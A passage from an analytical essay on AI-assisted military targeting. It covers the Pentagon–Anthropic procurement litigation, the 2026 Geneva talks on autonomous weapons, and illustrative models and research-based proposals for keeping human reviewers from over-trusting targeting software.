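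The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected leaders and military commanders, rather than a supplier, should decide how a country fights, and that a crew can't depend on software that may refuse a lawful order. But "any lawful use" is a permissive standard here, since no law requires a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon's own directive allows autonomous weapons after a review. Anthropic's clause was therefore stricter than the rules that would replace it, but it was a fragile safeguard because the Pentagon could turn to a company without such a clause.

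The clause left decision support alone, as the directive does, so it didn't rule out Claude's role in Maven.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic because the law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the second case covers tampering by "any person," so the Pentagon didn't have to show hostile intent. The majority accepted that the restrictions trained into Claude could limit military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according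 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Either way, the judges are interpreting procurement law and haven't considered whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

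### The 2026 talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating one at the treaty's review conference that November, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

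They didn't succeed. Early on 21 November, the conference instead agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down."

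Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by vote, though its resolutions don't bind anyone. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine depends on drones for its survival, so its position is some evidence that a country at war can see a benefit in limits.

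Khaama Press doesn't name China among the opponents. China has said for years that it favours a ban, but its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks defines unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as ones that are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would still allow a drone that selects its own victims but has an off switch. China could support such a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

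The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. People approved the targets in Minab and Kabul, so even the binding agreement that Guterres wanted would probably not have applied there unless negotiators had extended it to targeting software. The expert group has until 2028 to agree on a text, and any party to the convention can block it.

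## Deciding how much checking time a decision gets

Checking a target lowers the chance of hitting the wrong thing but gives the right one more time to escape. How long a staff should check depends mainly on how soon the target may leave and how bad a mistake would be. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

### A formula for checking time

Suppose a staff strikes *t* minutes after a sensor detects a truck that may be a launcher. The strike's expected value is

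value = exp(−*kt*) × [(1 − *p*(*t*))*V* − *p*(*t*)*L*].

Here *V* is the value of a correct strike, *L* is the loss from a wrong one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that the staff are wrong about the truck after checking for *t* minutes. The first factor is the chance that the truck is still there. If *k* is 1/30, the truck stays for 30 minutes on average. Not striking has a value of zero.

Let *p*(*t*) = 0.02 + 0.18·exp(−*t*/10). The chance of error starts at 20 percent, falls to about 9 percent after 10 minutes and 4 percent after 20, and never drops below 2 percent. The best time to strike is after about 33 minutes if a correct strike is worth 1 and a wrong one −20, or after about 16 minutes if a wrong one is worth −5.

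Waiting pays as long as the next minute of checking adds more value than the risk of escape takes away. The two are equal at

best *t* = 10 × ln[(1 + 1/(10*k*)) × 0.18(*V* + *L*) / (0.98*V* − 0.02*L*)].

| Average time before the target leaves | Best checking time if *L* = 5 | Best checking time if *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |
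| 2 hours | 28 minutes | 44 minutes |
| It never leaves | No limit | No limit |

A truck that stays for 10 minutes on average has only an 8 percent chance of still being there after 26 minutes. With *L* at 20, the staff would nearly always have to let it go. Letting it go is right here, because striking at any point in the first 18 minutes would do more harm than good on average.

Underestimating the loss is also worse than checking for too long. A staff that sets *L* at 5 when it is really 20 will strike after 16 minutes, which is worse than not striking. Waiting an hour instead of 33 minutes loses about half the value of the strike, but the value stays positive.

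For a building, *k* is zero, so the risk of escape is no reason to hurry. With *L* at 20, the value of the strike is 0.39 after half an hour of checking and 0.57 after an hour, and it cannot exceed 0.58. After an hour, the only reason to stop is that the reviewers have other targets to check.

The formula has serious limits. Staffs rarely know *p*, and after a strike they may never learn whether they were right. The law also doesn't let a commander trade civilian lives for military value at a fixed rate. If the launcher is about to fire at a city and stopping it is worth 10 instead of 1, the formula puts the best time to strike at 8 minutes, when the chance of error is still about 10 percent. Whether the commander may fire at that point still depends on the duties to verify the target and resolve doubt, however high *V* is.

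It also assumes that checking produces new evidence. Staff reviewed the Minab school several times without correcting its label. If *p* had stayed at 20 percent in the example, waiting would never have made the strike worthwhile, even with *L* at 5. The measures that follow are therefore worth having only if they add evidence or help people use the evidence they have.

### Expiry dates for target records

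An expiry date would take a record off the strike list when the evidence for it gets too old. The date should be counted from the last time someone confirmed what the building was for. If it were counted from the last review, each careless review of the school would have renewed the record.

The Pentagon's platform already had alerts for old records, but CNN's sources say commanders set them aside. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one source as saying of the record, "It was obviously old info." An expiry date would therefore have to block the strike until someone rechecks the record or a named commander signs a reason for going ahead without a check.

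According to the same account, analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order makes sense if commanders hold off on striking the fixed sites until analysts have checked them. Instead, commanders struck some of them on the first day, even though these were the targets they had the most time to check.

Keeping target records current takes a lot of work. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff updated several thousand old targets in North Korea, using new satellite images and other sources. The critical ones alone took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). At 3,000 targets a year, the staff would finish about eight a day. A headquarters could reduce the work by giving records of buildings in towns a short expiry date and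 records of isolated missile silos a longer one.

### Linking analysts' notes to the target database

The 2019 note about the school was stored in a tool that was not linked to MIDB, the main targeting database. The Pentagon acknowledges in its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that "no single interoperable solution has emerged." MIDB also supplies the no-strike lists, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a school recorded there as a naval facility can be missing from the list that should protect it.

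Buying a newer database would not be enough. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the outdated intelligence came from both MIDB and its partly automated successor, MARS.

A link is most useful if a note that contradicts a record suspends the record until someone settles the matter. Otherwise, a busy targeteer may not open the note. Reading it takes about a minute, but settling the contradiction may require a new satellite image. Building the link is a large engineering job, but the military would do it once, before any particular strike. In June 2026 the Pentagon also introduced an effort to use AI agents for automated checks, like comparing targets with public maps. There are no published results yet.

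### Asking for a judgement before showing the machine's

A reviewer who writes down what she sees before the software shows its label can compare the label with her own judgment. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested this order with 130 people in Britain, using two well-known puzzles. People without help got 33 percent of answers right, compared with 49 percent for those who could consult ChatGPT from the start and 67 percent for those invited to answer alone first. The last group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions.

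ChatGPT was always right in this experiment, so people may only have learned to make better use of good advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which bears more directly on bad advice, found that making people think first reduced overreliance on AI more than giving them explanations did. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others, and people tended to like a system less the better they did with it.

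The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three measures of this kind failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much friction can tire people and lower their performance. A targeting officer should therefore not have to fill in a long form. One line, such as "long truck, probably a tanker, low confidence", would take perhaps 15 seconds.

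The confidence rating is useful in itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 82 percent of the time at the lowest confidence and 36 percent at the highest. This was a post hoc analysis of a small group. Still, an officer who drops a low-confidence answer as soon as the machine disagrees has done little to check the machine independently, so a headquarters could send those cases to someone else.

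### Keeping two judgements independent

A stricter version never shows the first reviewer the machine's answer. If she and the machine agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the machine's advice decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a person sees the advice and then decides. The study used more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and the detection of faked videos. The researchers worked out what the procedure would have produced by combining people's unaided answers, so nobody used it live.

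Independent judgement did better in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The gain came from accepting more of the machine's correct answers. When the machine was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, while people who had the machine as an adviser kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time.

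That difference matters a great deal if the machine misidentifies a school as a barracks. If 1,000 proposed strikes had the average rates that Berger and colleagues found, the first reviewer would reject 210 real targets and 130 false ones.

| What happens after a disagreement | Real targets approved (of 210) | False targets approved (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the machine's advice and decides | 71 | 26 |
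| A second person breaks the tie | 149 | 69 |
| The strike waits for new evidence | 0 for now | 0 for now |

The tie-breaker gets more cases right overall but lets through more than twice as many false targets. For buildings, waiting is the better rule because the 210 real ones will still be there. The rates come from doctors and members of the public, so they only illustrate the choice.

Breast screening gives some idea of how much working time checking takes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The clinic needed half as many independent readings and found as many cancers, but the number of cases that went to arbitration rose by 38 percent. In a second evaluation, human readings fell by 41 percent and arbitration rose by 11 percent. A headquarters that replaced one of two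 human reviews with software could similarly save time on routine cases and use some of it for disputed ones.

### Showing sources and doubt

*AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explaining a recommendation reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. If software labels a building a command post, a paragraph explaining why probably doesn't make the label that easy to check. Showing the dated photograph behind the label makes checking easy enough, because an officer can see in seconds that the photograph is seven years old. This takes almost no time if the system has kept the link to the source.

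A targeting officer also needs a way to say she doesn't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to judge 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. When they had money at stake, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. People with money at stake were also more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. An officer whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" cannot decline to judge. The screen should have a third button, "cannot tell," that keeps the target off the list, and using it shouldn't count against her.

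A confidence label can also change which cases people examine closely. In a German screening programme, the worklist showed radiologists which mammograms the AI had marked normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the "normal" ones in a row and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the programs worked poorly together. Targeting staff under pressure could approve a whole page of "high confidence" targets in one sitting, so the system should mix those targets with the others.

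### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A headquarters can learn how many mistakes its reviewers catch by adding known mistakes to the queue. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In targeting, a planted file might describe a clinic as a barracks and include an image that shows ambulances outside. The software must remove the file after the reviewer has answered so that it never reaches a crew.

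*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows what such a test can uncover. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Observing them only when the suggestions were right would have made the two groups seem about equally good.

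The test needs many planted files to estimate the reviewers' catch rate precisely. If they catch 16 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. At 20 minutes each, 100 files take about 33 hours of reviewers' time, which a headquarters can spread over several weeks.

The result also applies only to the kinds of error someone thought to plant. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that an unusually high share of cancers in a reading list may unconsciously change how readily a radiologist flags a case. Reviewers who expect many planted errors may similarly be more suspicious than usual, which is good for the targets but means the measured detection rate overstates how well reviewers do on an ordinary day.

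### Limiting how many targets one reviewer gets

A cap forces a commander who wants more strikes to find more reviewers. Otherwise, extra targets reduce the time for checking each one without any officer having to decide to reduce it. Wood and Rebera argue that judgement is a limited resource, which is one reason for a cap. Another is that in experiments on time pressure, hurried people missed more and accepted more of the machine's errors.

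The formula can help set the limit. Suppose one reviewer spends an eight-hour shift reviewing buildings, with *V* at 1, *L* at 20 and the same error rates as before.

| Targets per shift | Minutes for each | Expected wrong strikes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 34 | 0.4 | +6.4 |
| 24 | 20 | 1.1 | +1.6 |
| 48 | 10 | 4.1 | −39 |

The best number of targets to approve is about 14. If the reviewer approves 24, the total value falls by three-quarters. If she approves 48, striking nothing would be better. The exact figures depend on the invented error rates, but the result would be similar wherever early checking removes most of the errors and a wrong strike does much more harm than a correct one does good. Breaks would lower the best number further.

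### What training can add

Training takes no time during an operation. It may help, since the West Point cadets had a low rate of following wrong advice, but Kahn and colleagues could not separate its effect from other differences. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI, and on balance disagreed that it is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

Medical studies differ on how far experience protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still lost nearly half their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for swollen blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a swelling, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. Very experienced readers rated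 63 percent as unremarkable with or without the AI. The sample was tiny, and an eight-hour course on operating Maven is unlikely to have an effect comparable to years of practice.

### A separate team that argues against the strike

The Air Force's inspector general recommended a challenge team after the Kabul strike. In the breast screening study, second readers were more likely to correct the AI's wrong first opinion than a person's. They may have been reluctant to contradict a colleague, which would be a greater problem in an organisation with ranks. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent) than when a person did (85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms.

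The team should include some of the best people available. Berger and colleagues found that a weak first reviewer did 17 percentage points better when a strong second person broke ties than when given AI advice. Even strong reviewers gained almost 6 points. A weak second person made results slightly worse. Since the second person sees only the disputed cases, a few good analysts could support many reviewers.

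Challengers can also ask whether a lawful strike should go ahead, a question that software is poorly placed to answer. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser says whether it should, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. In the essay's hypothetical example, the force may lawfully kill an enemy commander who is in secret ceasefire talks, so even a perfect identification would not settle whether to strike.

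Such teams require people but add little time, because they can work while the staff prepare the strike. The Pentagon once had around 200 people working to reduce civilian harm, according to Straight Arrow News. After cutting posts, it refilled a handful of them for the Iran campaign.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

The War on the Rocks essay also proposes using AI as a "live red team" that tests every recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It reports no trial of the idea, and it acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab is a narrower version of the same idea.

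People may pay little attention to such warnings. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one AI advised participants on which treatments to avoid. Its advice, good or bad, changed their decisions little overall. But when it wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of participants choosing that treatment fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. Treating an infection differs from choosing a target, and a warning that blocks a strike would not depend on persuading anyone.

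To be useful, the software's objection to a target would have to be something a person can check quickly, such as "the 2018 image shows a football pitch." Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the software flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. People would have to check 16 real problems and 98 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, that would take 38 hours, compared with 333 hours for checking all 1,000. But the software would miss four wrong targets, so it is better for choosing which files get a longer look than for clearing the rest. It will probably miss more if it uses only the database that produced the mistake.

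### A building that isn't going anywhere

A staff can use nearly all of these measures for a building, and should do most of the work in the weeks before an operation. Someone confirms from a recent image what the building is for and sets a date when that confirmation expires. Two analysts who haven't seen the label each describe the building. If either says "school" or "cannot tell," the target stays off the list until new evidence settles the question, no matter how many other people have approved the target.

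If each of the two descriptions takes 10 minutes and the full review takes 30, one building takes 50 minutes of work. A thousand buildings take 833 hours, or a five-day week for 21 people. That is little work for the opening of a war, especially when many of the sites have been on file for years. If the order to attack comes too suddenly to verify every building, strikes on the unverified ones can wait.

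A building can still become urgent, for example if trucks arrive to remove the weapons inside. The target is then the weapons, and the staff should base the time limit on how long the trucks will take to remove them. They also have fresh evidence, because someone has just seen the weapons. An urgent report about a person inside also gives a reason to hurry, but it doesn't confirm what the building is, so it shouldn't shorten the check of the building's identity.

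### A launcher that may drive off

With a launcher, the staff gain most by getting evidence faster. Suppose a second sensor makes the chance of error fall twice as fast, so that *p*(*t*) is 0.02 + 0.18·exp(−*t*/5). With *L* at 20 and an average stay of 30 minutes, the best time to strike moves from 33 minutes to 19. The chance that the truck is still there rises from 34 to 53 percent, and the chance of error falls slightly, from 2.7 to 2.4 percent. Without the second sensor, a strike at 19 minutes would be worth almost nothing.

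Staff can prepare for this before any truck appears. The commander decides what evidence a strike will need, such as two independent sensors and a clear view of the people nearby, and staff keep drones or radars ready to supply it. When the truck pulls out, the analyst writes her one-line description before seeing the software's label. While others work on the identification, one person only watches the area for civilians and has a direct line to whoever can stop the missile.

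There is no time for a full outside review or a new search of every database, but software can still check the no-strike list and compare coordinates in seconds. If the truck starts to move before the evidence is complete, the staff should keep tracking it rather than fire for fear of losing the chance. The formula treats an escaped target as lost for good, but a drone that follows the truck may get a better view of it ten minutes later. If the crew raises a missile to fire, the urgency and the evidence both increase, and the commander can act much sooner.

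### A warning that goes to leaders

Analysts can warn leaders of an attack in stages instead of choosing a single moment that may be too early or too late. They can report at once that one sensor shows a launch, say what could confirm or refute it and by when, and then send corrections. In the earlier example, where comparing the evidence took 12 of the 20 minutes available, an early notice would let leaders gather and ask questions during those 12 minutes.

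Leaders may treat the first report as settled, so it should list its sources, indicate whether they are independent, and allow "cannot yet tell" as an answer. One analyst should look only for innocent explanations, such as a faulty sensor or an announced test. Analysts should also write down their own probability estimates before reading a language model's summary.

Annett uses the term "human-near-the-loop" for people who influence how a system frames a problem and what thresholds it uses. For warnings, this work matters more than final approval, because leaders may never see the alternatives the software left out. People can decide in peacetime what wording the software may use and how much evidence it must have before it labels something an attack.

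How long leaders should wait depends on what they are about to do. A step they can reverse, such as calling advisers together, needs hardly any checking. If a step would do as much harm when wrong as good when right, it is worth taking even with a 20 percent chance of error. But with the error rates in the formula, the chance of error never falls below 2 percent, so no amount of checking justifies a step that would do more than 49 times as much harm when wrong as good when right. Retaliating for an attack that may not have happened would be such a step, and leaders would need a different kind of evidence before taking it. Even a reversible step needs some thought if the other side can see it, as when country A's launchers left their shelters in the radar example.
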